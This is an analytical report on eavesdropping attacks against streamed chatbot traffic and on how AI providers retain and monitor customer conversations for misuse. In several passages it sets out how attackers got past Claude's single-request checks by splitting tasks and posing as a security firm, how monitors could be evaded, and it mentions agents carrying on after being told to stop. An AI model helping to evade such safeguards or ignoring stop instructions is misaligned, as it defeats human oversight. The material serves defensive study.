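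In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, the closest thing to a replication in 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tested broader categories. They collected 60,000 chats from only 60 different prompts, using ten freely available models on their own server. Using only the replies, their classifier identified the type of request 67% of the time on prompts it had never seen, against 17% for guessing. The six types included summarising, programming and mathematics, so a correct classification would reveal what kind of help someone wanted but not what it was about.

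Traffic from AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, may reveal more than traffic from chats. Pouryousef and colleagues also had teams of agents work on ten kinds of task, including bargaining and contract analysis. From the encrypted traffic, they identified the kind of task about 85% of the time. With traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was 67% to 78%, depending on how the team was organised. When they trained the classifier on one way of organising the team and tested it on another, accuracy fell to 52%, so an eavesdropper who didn't know how a ministry had set up its agents would do worse.

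Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tried instead to identify which specialised agents people use, and could usually tell 50 such agents apart by their traffic. They then tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real people, the correct occupational group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses 69% of the time. An organisation's choice of agents may reveal its interests in the same way, for example if a bank suddenly starts using an agent for company valuations.

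### Padding, grouping and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Random padding adds meaningless text of varying length to each piece of the reply. Grouping holds tokens back and sends several together. Dummy packets are fake messages mixed in with the real ones. The table shows the classifiers' scores for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
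|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data in each message |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping worked much better for most of the other models tested, where sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But it is not a dependable defence, because the best classifier still scored 91% on Claude 3 Haiku, which already sent about six tokens at a time in the main experiment. Padding disguises the size of each piece but not its timing, and McDonald and Bar Or suspect that the sizes still form a pattern over a whole reply.

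Microsoft says padding has reduced the attack on its own service to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. The scores are not enough to confirm this. Claude 3 Haiku's score without padding was slightly lower than GPT-4o mini's with padding, yet the classifier could still identify 5% of the target chats for Claude without a false alarm in the test. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different datasets.

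Cloudflare added random padding to its AI services in March 2024, in response to the work of Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. The main Whisper Leak scores all date from before these fixes, so they don't show how exposed those four companies' customers are now.

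According to OpenAI's programming documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, OpenAI adds the padding by default, but a customer who trusts the network can switch it off to save bandwidth. A programmer might do this to cut costs without asking the people whose questions the padding protects.

A provider's padding also covers only its own connection. Many law firms and hospitals use applications that another company has built on a large provider's model. The provider may pad or group the text it sends to that company, but the company's server then streams the reply to the user in its own way, often one token at a time. In the *NetEcho* experiments, the classifier identified the disease 92% of the time for a chatbot built on GPT-4o, compared with 73% for GPT-4o's own interface. Of the seven common arrangements that Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined, only the large providers'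 own chatbots had full protection.

The surest remedy is to stop streaming. If the service sends the whole reply at once, a watcher learns roughly how long it is and how long it took to write, but not the pattern of packet sizes and timings that streaming produces. Microsoft recommends this to worried users, along with a virtual private network (VPN), which adds another layer of encryption. Users then have to wait for each full answer, which would annoy someone chatting on a phone, but a ministry preparing a negotiating brief could probably wait a minute.

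### When the provider cannot read the text

Whisper Leak works the same way whether or not the provider can read the chat. Zero data retention doesn't prevent it, because the attacker records the size and timing of the encrypted traffic while the reply is being sent. Customer-managed keys don't prevent it either, because they protect stored data. Hardware that hides the text from the provider does not by itself change the size or timing of the traffic. A provider could truthfully promise that none of its staff will ever see a ministry's questions, and a foreign telephone company carrying the traffic might still work out that some of them were about sanctions.

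A provider that had given up reading its customers' text could use the same method to look for misuse, but traffic is a poor guide to whether behaviour is harmful. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how firms can find AI agents that their staff run without permission, existing research shows that agents' behaviour can in principle be learned from network traffic. However, *ANT* (2026), a test of 13 existing methods on agents' traffic, found that they often missed malicious tasks that resembled ordinary ones, and someone planning a cyberattack would have good reason to make the work look ordinary.

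## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models

Encrypted traffic reveals too little for a provider to recognise misuse, so a provider that wants to link suspicious requests usually keeps the text. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners. As a condition of using either, it kept prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR). Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse.

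### What changed on 9 June

Anthropic's help page for the launch, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, says the rule affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep ZDR for other Claude models but had to switch on retention wherever they wanted to use the new ones. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their chats. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the research firm Forrester warned its clients that the rule overrode ZDR agreements they had already negotiated, with no way to opt out.

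Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned that many organisations had used Fable while mistakenly believing that ZDR applied. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's report that Anthropic's server rejects requests for Fable from organisations with ZDR. A customer is more likely to have its data retained unknowingly through a supplier. Forrester points out that any software vendor could start using the new models overnight. If the vendor of a law firm's document-review software upgraded, the firm's documents might end up in Anthropic's logs.

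On 12 June, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. Fable returned on 1 July with the rule unchanged. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the rule and described 30 days as a minimum. Anthropic was also replacing the rule for businesses with a system that lets them keep the logs on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). Some eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR) during the transition.

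### Who can open the stored text

Anthropic's automated systems check the stored text, and staff may open it only in certain circumstances. Anthropic has loosened its description of those circumstances since June. The table compares the launch page with its successor, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

| Control | At launch, June 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| When staff can read a conversation | Only if it is flagged for potential serious harm, or the customer asks in writing | Through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for potential harm |
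| Who can read it | A small set of approved reviewers | The same |
| Copying | Reviewers' tools prevent copying, export and download | Not mentioned |
| Record of access | A tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot change | The same |
| Reasons to keep text beyond 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal requirement | An automated flag or a legal requirement |

The last row matters most to a customer whose work resembles misuse. At launch, Anthropic needed an investigation to keep a conversation past 30 days, but under the later wording an automated flag is enough. The *Covered Models* page still refers to an investigation, so Anthropic's pages are inconsistent. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, as under ZDR, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

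An access log deters curious employees only if somebody checks it. Eligible organisations can ask for audit logs of access to their data and for encryption keys that they control. Everyone else has to rely on Anthropic to notice improper access and tell them. According to Forrester, Anthropic's white paper on the security and privacy design of its retention and review covers the uses of the data, the safeguards, and when Anthropic keeps data for longer.

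It is also unclear where retained text goes when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic says data retained through Amazon Bedrock stays with Amazon. But Amazon said in its launch announcement, as quoted on Hacker Neus (a mirror of a discussion forum), that once customers agree to retention their data "will leave AWS’s data and security boundary". Customers who chose Amazon to keep their text away from Anthropic would want this settled in the contract.

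### Why one request may not be enough

Anthropic's simplest example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a chance *p* of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a filter that stops 99.5% of attempts, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one request through.

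This example is a weak argument for storing everyone's text, though. Most of the attempts fail, and if the classifier catches the failures, one account accumulates a long run of flags. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results under ZDR, so it could notice the run without storing any harmless conversations.

A harmful project is harder to catch when someone splits it into innocent-looking parts. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

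Bayes' rule shows how weak clues add up. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a certain kind of question is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. If the questions are independent clues, each one doubles the odds:

odds after *n* questions = (1 / 9,999) × 2ⁿ.

After one question, the probability that the user is an attacker is only 0.02%. It rises to about 9% after ten questions and about 77% after fifteen. A system that judges each question separately stays at the 0.02% estimate because it never combines the evidence.

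But the clues are often not independent. A bank's security team asks about weaknesses, remote access and detection tools all day, so the provider learns little from the fifteenth such question that it didn't learn from the first. Looking across requests can find more attackers, but can also make an innocent specialist look like one.

The doubling calculation also needs only a running score for each account, not the text. The better reason to keep the text is that a provider can later search it for things it didn't know to look for at the time. If Anthropic learns on the twentieth day of a new way around its safeguards, it can search the previous weeks for anyone who used it. A score calculated before the discovery would not help. According to Forrester, Anthropic's reasons for the rule included new attacks, new ways around the safeguards, and the need to reduce false alarms.

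Stored text can also protect the customer. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes criminals who take over a customer's account, or steal an API key (the password a program uses to reach the model), and then attack that customer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is the most direct evidence for the rule, but the summary omits how many attacks there were and whether any of the victims had ZDR.

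### What the published cases show

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It divided the work into small technical tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security firm. Checks on single requests evidently let many of those tasks through. Anthropic wrote that it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, and it spent the next ten days investigating how far the campaign had spread.

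The case supports looking for patterns across requests, and the ten-day investigation would have been very difficult without records. It doesn't show that Anthropic needed to end ZDR, because nothing in the published account suggests that the attackers had it.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a larger operation in which Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations, including government agencies. They took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency. They ran several lines of work in parallel and used saved files to carry targets and instructions from one session to the next. Some of their agents kept working while the operators were away.

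Cross-request detection is well suited to catching an operation organised like that. The account of how one session led to the next must have come from records of many sessions, so logs probably helped Anthropic reconstruct the operation. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the operators, what its single-request checks missed, or whether stored logs helped it discover the operation.

Other cases in the same report are more informative, and they point in different directions.

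| Case | Could one exchange reveal it? | What Anthropic says about detection |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20 dating apps whose "people" were mostly AI | No, the deception was not visible inside any exchange | Many of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which it often disrupts through broader checks on account abuse |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Yes, the user gave Claude the talking points | Outside researchers tipped it off |
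| Grant proposal to enhance the chikungunya virus | Yes | A biology classifier blocked the requests, and an investigation followed |
| Chinese AI companies copying Claude's abilities | Sometimes, from prompts meant to extract its reasoning | It uses metadata to find proxy accounts, and classifiers to recognise extraction |

The dating network is the clearest example of misuse that checking requests one at a time could not have caught. Its instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people who were meant to believe the characters were human. Yet the accounts' links to proxy networks, which hide where requests come from, could have exposed the operators without anyone reading the chats.

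The chikungunya case is the only one in which ZDR clearly hindered Anthropic. The proposal came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, and used a ZDR service to hide their text. Anthropic learned about the platform through an investigation that began with blocked requests, and the platform's developers had also used Claude through accounts outside the ZDR service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners that offered ZDR.

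Stolen keys are the best reason to keep logs even for respectable customers. One criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. A 30-day window suits attacks that last weeks, but it would miss the start of longer ones.

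None of these cases tests the rule, because the attackers used weaker Claude models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos apart from one attempt at copying, though Fable was publicly available for only about two months of the period covered, which runs to August. Blocking may also have driven attackers elsewhere. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because the safeguards spoiled the results, and its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. ZDR remains available on the weaker Claude models, so the rule covers none of the models on which Anthropic has caught hackers.

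### Clio: summaries in place of transcripts

Anthropic already had a way to look for patterns in conversations without having staff read them. In December 2024 it introduced Clio, a four-step process for studying how people use Claude, and it also used Clio to find abuse.

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
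3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again leaving out private details.
4. The system arranges the groups into broader ones, so that an analyst can start with "programming" and work down.

Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees see only broad patterns and never the raw conversations. Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

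In September 2024, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but many accounts used prompts with the same structure. Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers, which had confused ordinary programming questions about security with hacking. Correcting such mistakes would benefit sensitive users.

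The 94% figure is weak evidence that Clio can find attackers, since sorting invented chats by topic is much easier than spotting a few people who are trying to look ordinary. The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides a single spy with an unusual project, though a spam network with hundreds of similar accounts would still show up. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore let specialised staff trace Clio's results back to accounts, which weakens the privacy protection for anyone in a suspicious group.

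Clio also needs conversations to summarise, and it reduces how much people read but not how much the company stores or concludes. A description of a group of conversations, such as "restructuring sovereign debt", contains no private details, but it would reveal something about a ministry's intentions if most of the accounts in the group belonged to that ministry.

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, so nobody can say exactly how much might slip through. In 2025, researchers at Google presented Urania, which produces similar summaries with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let *M* be the whole process, and let *D* and *D′* be two collections of conversations that differ in only one. For every set *S* of possible outputs, the guarantee is

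P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

This means that adding or removing one conversation can hardly change what the analyst sees. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Urania adds random noise when it groups the conversations and when it picks the common keywords in each group. A language model then writes the summary from the keywords alone. Google's researchers tried to work out whether a particular conversation was in the data, and their attack did worse against Urania than against a system modelled on Clio.

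This guarantee protects an organisation much less than an individual. For a group of *k* conversations, ε grows to *k*ε. With ε = 1, a single conversation can make a given output at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. Ten conversations can make it up to about 22,000 times as likely, which is hardly a limit. A bank that holds thousands of conversations about one takeover would need a guarantee that covered the whole bank. But the same guarantee would also hide a criminal who held thousands of conversations through one account, because differential privacy does not distinguish between the two kinds of customer.

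### What customers objected to

In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable within a day of the launch while its lawyers studied the rule. Windows Central describes a worry that employees would accidentally share confidential details, and that a safety flag would then expose those details to a rival company. At the same time, Microsoft was offering Fable to its cloud customers.

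The rule caused a different problem for banks and law firms, because it meant Anthropic held their clients' data. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explains that a firm that adds such a supplier has to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Many firms are also bound by rules about who may see privileged legal documents or unpublished financial information, and even an approved reviewer at Anthropic is an outsider under those rules. Lutkus adds that American lawyers have a professional duty to understand the risks of the technology they use, so a quiet change to a help page can become a compliance problem.

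These complaints are about who holds and reads the data. According to Anthropic, customers generally understood the safety value of retention but found it difficult to use models that required it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its customers as sympathetic. Still, large banks already monitor their own staff for misuse, so they would plausibly accept a similar check on their AI agents.

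### Courts, intruders and insiders

Every version of Anthropic's rule lets the company keep data longer when the law requires it. OpenAI faced such a requirement in May 2025, when the court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered it to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The obligation lasted until late September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, a safeguard that had not protected AOL's users well.

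OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never stored their data. Anthropic's rule removed that protection for anyone who wanted its best model. A ministry that moved from ZDR to Fable would have had a month of conversations stored instead of none, and a court could have ordered them kept for much longer because of a lawsuit that did not involve the ministry.

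In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details but no conversations. That suggests Anthropic kept conversations separate from its business records, but it doesn't show how well the conversations are protected against a determined attack. A customer list can also be sensitive, since it may reveal that a foreign ministry has begun using Claude.

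Contractors have misused their access too. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few people at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models their jobs did not require. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that the opening lasted several weeks, although Anthropic closed it the day it found out. The contractors reached no customer data, according to ai.rud.is.

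A related failure on the same platforms supports both sides. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting that switched off the biology filters for contractors also stopped Anthropic from recording what the filters would have caught. An outsider might reasonably ask whether the log of staff access could also fail unnoticed. But because Anthropic had kept the conversations, it could check them afterwards, and it found no worrying misuse.

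Anthropic does not promise to keep out the best-resourced attackers. Its protections for its model weights, the files that make up the model, do not cover sophisticated insiders or government hackers with previously unknown techniques, as ai.rud.is reports. It says no leading AI developer meets that standard. Conversation logs may have different defences, but they are unlikely to be better protected than the weights, the company's most valuable asset.

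### What Anthropic learned about foreign states

A foreign government might worry more about Anthropic itself than about thieves. The September threat report describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions. The search found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In one case, a researcher drafting progress reports for a state programme had deliberately obscured the names of the toxin and viral proteins under study, but Anthropic still worked out the general nature of the project. Anthropic writes that such disclosures contain information useful for defence, and that seeing research priorities early creates an opening for policy action.

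Of the public cases, this one comes closest to a provider learning a government's plans from its queries. The researchers had hidden their locations to use a service that was closed to them, so they were not ordinary customers with a contract. Anthropic was also looking for biological threats, which most people would want somebody to find. But the same search would work on a finance ministry's debt plans, and only Anthropic's policy, and perhaps its contracts, prevent it.

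Anthropic found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had been secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic saw the work of people who did not know they were using its model. One of them was working with data from a Russian defence agency, and the requests contained working passwords for a government database. Choosing a provider from a friendly country does not protect users if that provider forwards their requests to a company in an unfriendly one.

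### Google Cloud's rules for "Advanced AI"

Anthropic was not the only company to keep a month of text. Google Cloud sells other companies' models alongside its own, and it puts the strongest outside models in a category called "Advanced AI". The category includes all versions of Claude Mythos and Fable, and several of OpenAI's GPT models. The category's monitoring rules depend on who made the model and on whether the customer has a master agreement, a contract with Google that replaces the standard online terms.

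| Models on Google Cloud | What Google logs | Storage | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Google models | Prompts, when a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Yes, but customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses, at Google's discretion | Up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Yes, for flagged prompts, but customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |
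| "Advanced AI" models from other companies | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Google staff may assess flagged prompts |

A bank with a master agreement could therefore use Google's own cyber model without human review, but Google's employees might read its flagged prompts if it used Claude Fable. Google says its arrangement for customers with master agreements meets ZDR standards, even though it may log their text for a month, because the logs stay inside the customer's environment and no person reviews them. Under Anthropic's original rule, the same text would have counted as retained.

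Customers using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Two companies' systems may then examine the same question, and either could raise a false alarm. Some model makers offer zero data retention (ZDR) on particular models, and a customer can be exempted from the "Advanced AI" terms with the maker's approval.

Google does not encrypt any of these monitoring logs with customer-managed keys. A ministry that had paid to control the keys to its files on Google Cloud would not control the keys to the logs of what it asked.

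## Automated monitoring of logs that the customer keeps

A ministry that uses Claude Fable under the 30-day rule has to trust Anthropic or a cloud company with a month of logs of its questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have built systems that leave those logs with the customer while software searches them for misuse. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026 and began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November.

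Both companies promise that their staff will not see the text. But software still scans it, and OpenAI receives a conclusion whenever the software flags something.

### How OpenAI handles a suspicious pattern

Suppose a bank employee asks a model on Monday about a weakness in some payment software, and on Thursday about what security tools can detect. OpenAI's existing checks evaluate each exchange separately, and neither looks alarming.

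The consultancy Convective describes the next steps, based on OpenAI's implementation guide. The system records an exchange if a classifier refers it for further review or a sampling rule selects it. It encrypts the question and answer and writes them to the bank's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, where they expire after 30 days. The bank must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the location of each record, but no copy.

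If the bank has switched on customer-managed keys, the monitoring software needs the bank's key as well as OpenAI's to open a record. The review is automatic, so the bank presumably lets the software use the bank's key without case-by-case approval.

When the software connects Monday's question with Thursday's, it sends the bank a full alert and sends OpenAI only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot open the text, even after an alert. The bank's security team investigates using its own records. The bank can send OpenAI some of the text to appeal, or to explain that the employee was testing the bank's defences.

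The choice of which exchanges to record may be a weak point. If an attacker asks 15 questions that all look harmless, the classifier may refer none of them. If a sampling rule picks 1 request in 100, the chance that at least two of the 15 are stored is about 1%, and at 1 in 10 it is about 45%. Convective gives no sampling rate. OpenAI could set the classifier to refer anything faintly suspicious, but then the bank would store much of its security team's ordinary work.

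### OpenAI's two fallback arrangements

When OpenAI stops offering a customer zero data retention (ZDR) for a model, it may use one of two other arrangements instead, according to its developer documentation.

Under the first, Private Retention with PSP (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. No person reviews the text unless the law requires it. For at least one of the interfaces covered, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. It says the same policy applies to its main text interface.

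If the legal exception lets a person read the text under a court order, somebody must be able to decrypt it. In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to anything it stored for them under PSP, and that its staff would have no copy. The documentation says that the logs are encrypted but not who holds the keys. A foreign ministry would want its contract to specify who does, because if OpenAI can decrypt the logs, an American court can probably make it do so.

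The second arrangement, Safety Retention, is the exception for severe risks described earlier, under which people at OpenAI may read what the classifiers flag.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on PSP for September. The paper now exists, and the documentation refers customers to Appendix A of the paper for the details of Private Retention.

### How Anthropic's system differs

EFS appears to keep all of a customer's conversations. Anthropic's software searches what Anthropic calls "a rolling window of traffic" for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. The September announcement doesn't give the length of the window. An attack made of harmless-looking questions would at least be in the log for the software to find.

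The bank in the example would keep the log in its own cloud account, with its own keys, access rules and record of who opened what. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has moved to the customer's storage. That wording implies that they hold the text briefly beforehand.

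When the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can retrieve the case from its storage or through a programming interface and add it to the system that collects the bank's other security alerts. The team then looks up the conversations in its own log and decides what to do.

The announcement does not say whether Anthropic learns anything from a Safety Case. It says that flags go directly to the customer and that EFS requires no review by Anthropic's employees, and it describes no report back to Anthropic and no appeal. Anthropic probably still learns something, because its ordinary ZDR terms let it keep the results of its safety classifiers. If those terms still apply, Anthropic could know that single requests from the bank looked suspicious without knowing what the wider search found.

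In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A bank that chose its own storage but not automated review might have wrongly assumed that no outsider could read its flagged conversations. Pogorelec reports that by the November beta, staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies could not review the content.

In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. EFS has since made that comparison out of date, because the customer now holds both the case and the alert, according to Anthropic's description.

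### Buying through a cloud company

On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its systems. For customers who have EFS, this largely answers the earlier question of whether text retained on Bedrock might leave Amazon. But Amazon's or Google's systems read the text, so a ministry that distrusts those companies gains less than one that distrusts only Anthropic.

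"Claude Platform on AWS" also supports EFS, but despite its name, it isn't among the versions Pogorelec lists as having safeguards run by the cloud company. Support for Microsoft's Foundry was still to come at the time of the beta. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention customers who buy its models through Microsoft, which has its own abuse monitoring.

| | OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | OpenAI, Private Retention | Anthropic EFS, direct | Anthropic EFS, Bedrock or Google-managed |
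|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Customer | OpenAI | Customer | Customer |
| Who runs the software that reads it | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon or Google |
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity | Category and severity | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| How to appeal | Send OpenAI some of the text | Send OpenAI some of the text | None described | None described |

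Neither system protects everyone in an organisation. PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so a ministry's contract does not protect an official who drafts a speech on a personal account. A provider's promise also does not cover outside services, so if a bank's AI agent sends a question to another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to the question.

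### What a category and severity would reveal

The label would reveal nothing about many sensitive plans, because the alerts concern misuse. A finance ministry working out how to restructure its debt, or a bank planning a takeover, has no reason to set one off. If the software works as OpenAI describes, these customers leave only metadata behind, such as when they used the model and how much.

A defence ministry is in a different position because its secret work may look like misuse. A run of high-severity cyber alerts could mean it is preparing an operation or responding to one. A biology alert from a military laboratory could reveal a research programme that the government has never acknowledged.

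A single label contains very little information. If there were eight categories and four levels of severity, it would have 32 possible values, or at most five bits. But a series of labels can be revealing when the observer knows whose they are. Suppose a bank's security team normally sets off two high-severity cyber alerts a fortnight, but eight when it is dealing with a break-in, and that a break-in happens in one fortnight out of 100. If the alerts arrive independently, the standard formula for random counts (the Poisson distribution) gives the ratio

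P(8 alerts | break-in) / P(8 alerts | no break-in) = (8/2)⁸ × e⁻⁶ ≈ 162.

Someone who saw eight alerts and nothing else should raise their estimate of the probability of a break-in from 1% to about 62%. Investors would pay for that information if the bank had not yet announced the break-in, and they could get it without reading any of the bank's questions.

OpenAI's index adds to this record, because it has to link each stored exchange to a customer and probably shows when the exchange took place. A thief who took the index and the alerts could not read the exchanges, but could see which weeks had been unusual. Delaying the alerts or reporting them in monthly totals would hide this pattern but also delay the response to a real attack.

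A false label might do more harm than a true one. If a foreign health ministry's conversation about vaccines sets off a severe biological alert, OpenAI has a record of the alert, but nobody there can read the conversation and discover the mistake. The ministry can correct the record by sending OpenAI the text, if its secrecy rules allow that.

### Which promises a customer can check

A customer can check some of this. The bank can see the records arrive in its storage and, if it logs access, see when someone uses its key to open them. It could also stage a mock attack to test the detection, ideally after warning the provider.

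The bank cannot see what the monitoring software does with a record after opening it. It also cannot confirm that the provider has kept no other copy, since the provider's machines had the text in readable form when the model answered. Its keys protect the stored record, but not the text during that earlier processing. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, overlooks this when it says in its endorsement of EFS that "customer data and identities never leave our side". If Cognition's agents use Claude, the text they send has to reach whichever company is running the model.

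Gogia told CBINEWS that the design is entirely feasible, because security teams have worked for a generation from derived measurements instead of raw content. Gogia thinks the hard part is verifying it. Neither company's announcement reports how many attacks its system catches or how many false alarms it raises. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators classify as globally important. Their endorsements show that the design suits large buyers, but they are not tests of whether it works.

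Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, may be part of the answer. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argued in the 2026 USENIX Security talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such tools can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali acknowledges in the abstract that these designs raise problems with trust boundaries, day-to-day operation, appeals, incidents and software updates.

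Updates are probably the most awkward of these for monitoring. Suppose a bank has inspected the software and confirmed that it reports only a category and a severity, but the provider then learns of a new kind of attack and wants to change the software immediately. Inspecting every change would give the attackers more time, but without inspection a later version could report more than the category and severity, or could search for something other than misuse, such as discussion of sanctions.

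Monitoring failures create a similar conflict. An engineer would normally look at the data that caused the failure, but these systems are supposed to prevent that.

### When the customer is the attacker

The customer often wants to catch the misuse as much as the provider does. A bank, for example, wants to catch criminals who steal its API key and employees who use its account to commit fraud. Both systems also check for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by carrying on after someone has told them to stop. The bank's staff are well placed to investigate all of these. They can find out whether the person who asked about payment software was testing it under contract, which someone at OpenAI might be unable to tell even from the full text.

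The arrangement works badly if the organisation itself, or the person who reviews its alerts, is the attacker. A front company would close each case, and it would also learn which of its activities had triggered the alerts and could adjust them. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement welcomes having "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected", which is reasonable for a regulated bank but would also appeal to a criminal.

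OpenAI has the stronger published answer. It receives the category and severity whatever the customer does, and it can restrict the account. It can also move a customer to Safety Retention and have people read what the classifiers flag from then on. However, OpenAI gives written notice before the move, so a guilty customer can stop the misuse or switch to another provider first.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover customers that ignore their own alerts. Anthropic's checks on single requests can still block the most obvious misuse as it happens, as they did in the chikungunya case. But if the platform behind that proposal had been using EFS, it would have received the Safety Cases.

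A dishonest customer could also interfere with the evidence, since it controls the storage and perhaps the keys. With its index, OpenAI should be able to notice if a record disappears early, and it could cut off a customer that withdrew its key. But the index cannot restore a deleted conversation, so an investigator might be left with only its category and severity.

### Attacks spread over several customers

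Some attackers that Anthropic has caught switched between stolen keys belonging to different organisations. Customer-held logs could make this tactic more effective, because each victim's storage would contain only part of the attack.

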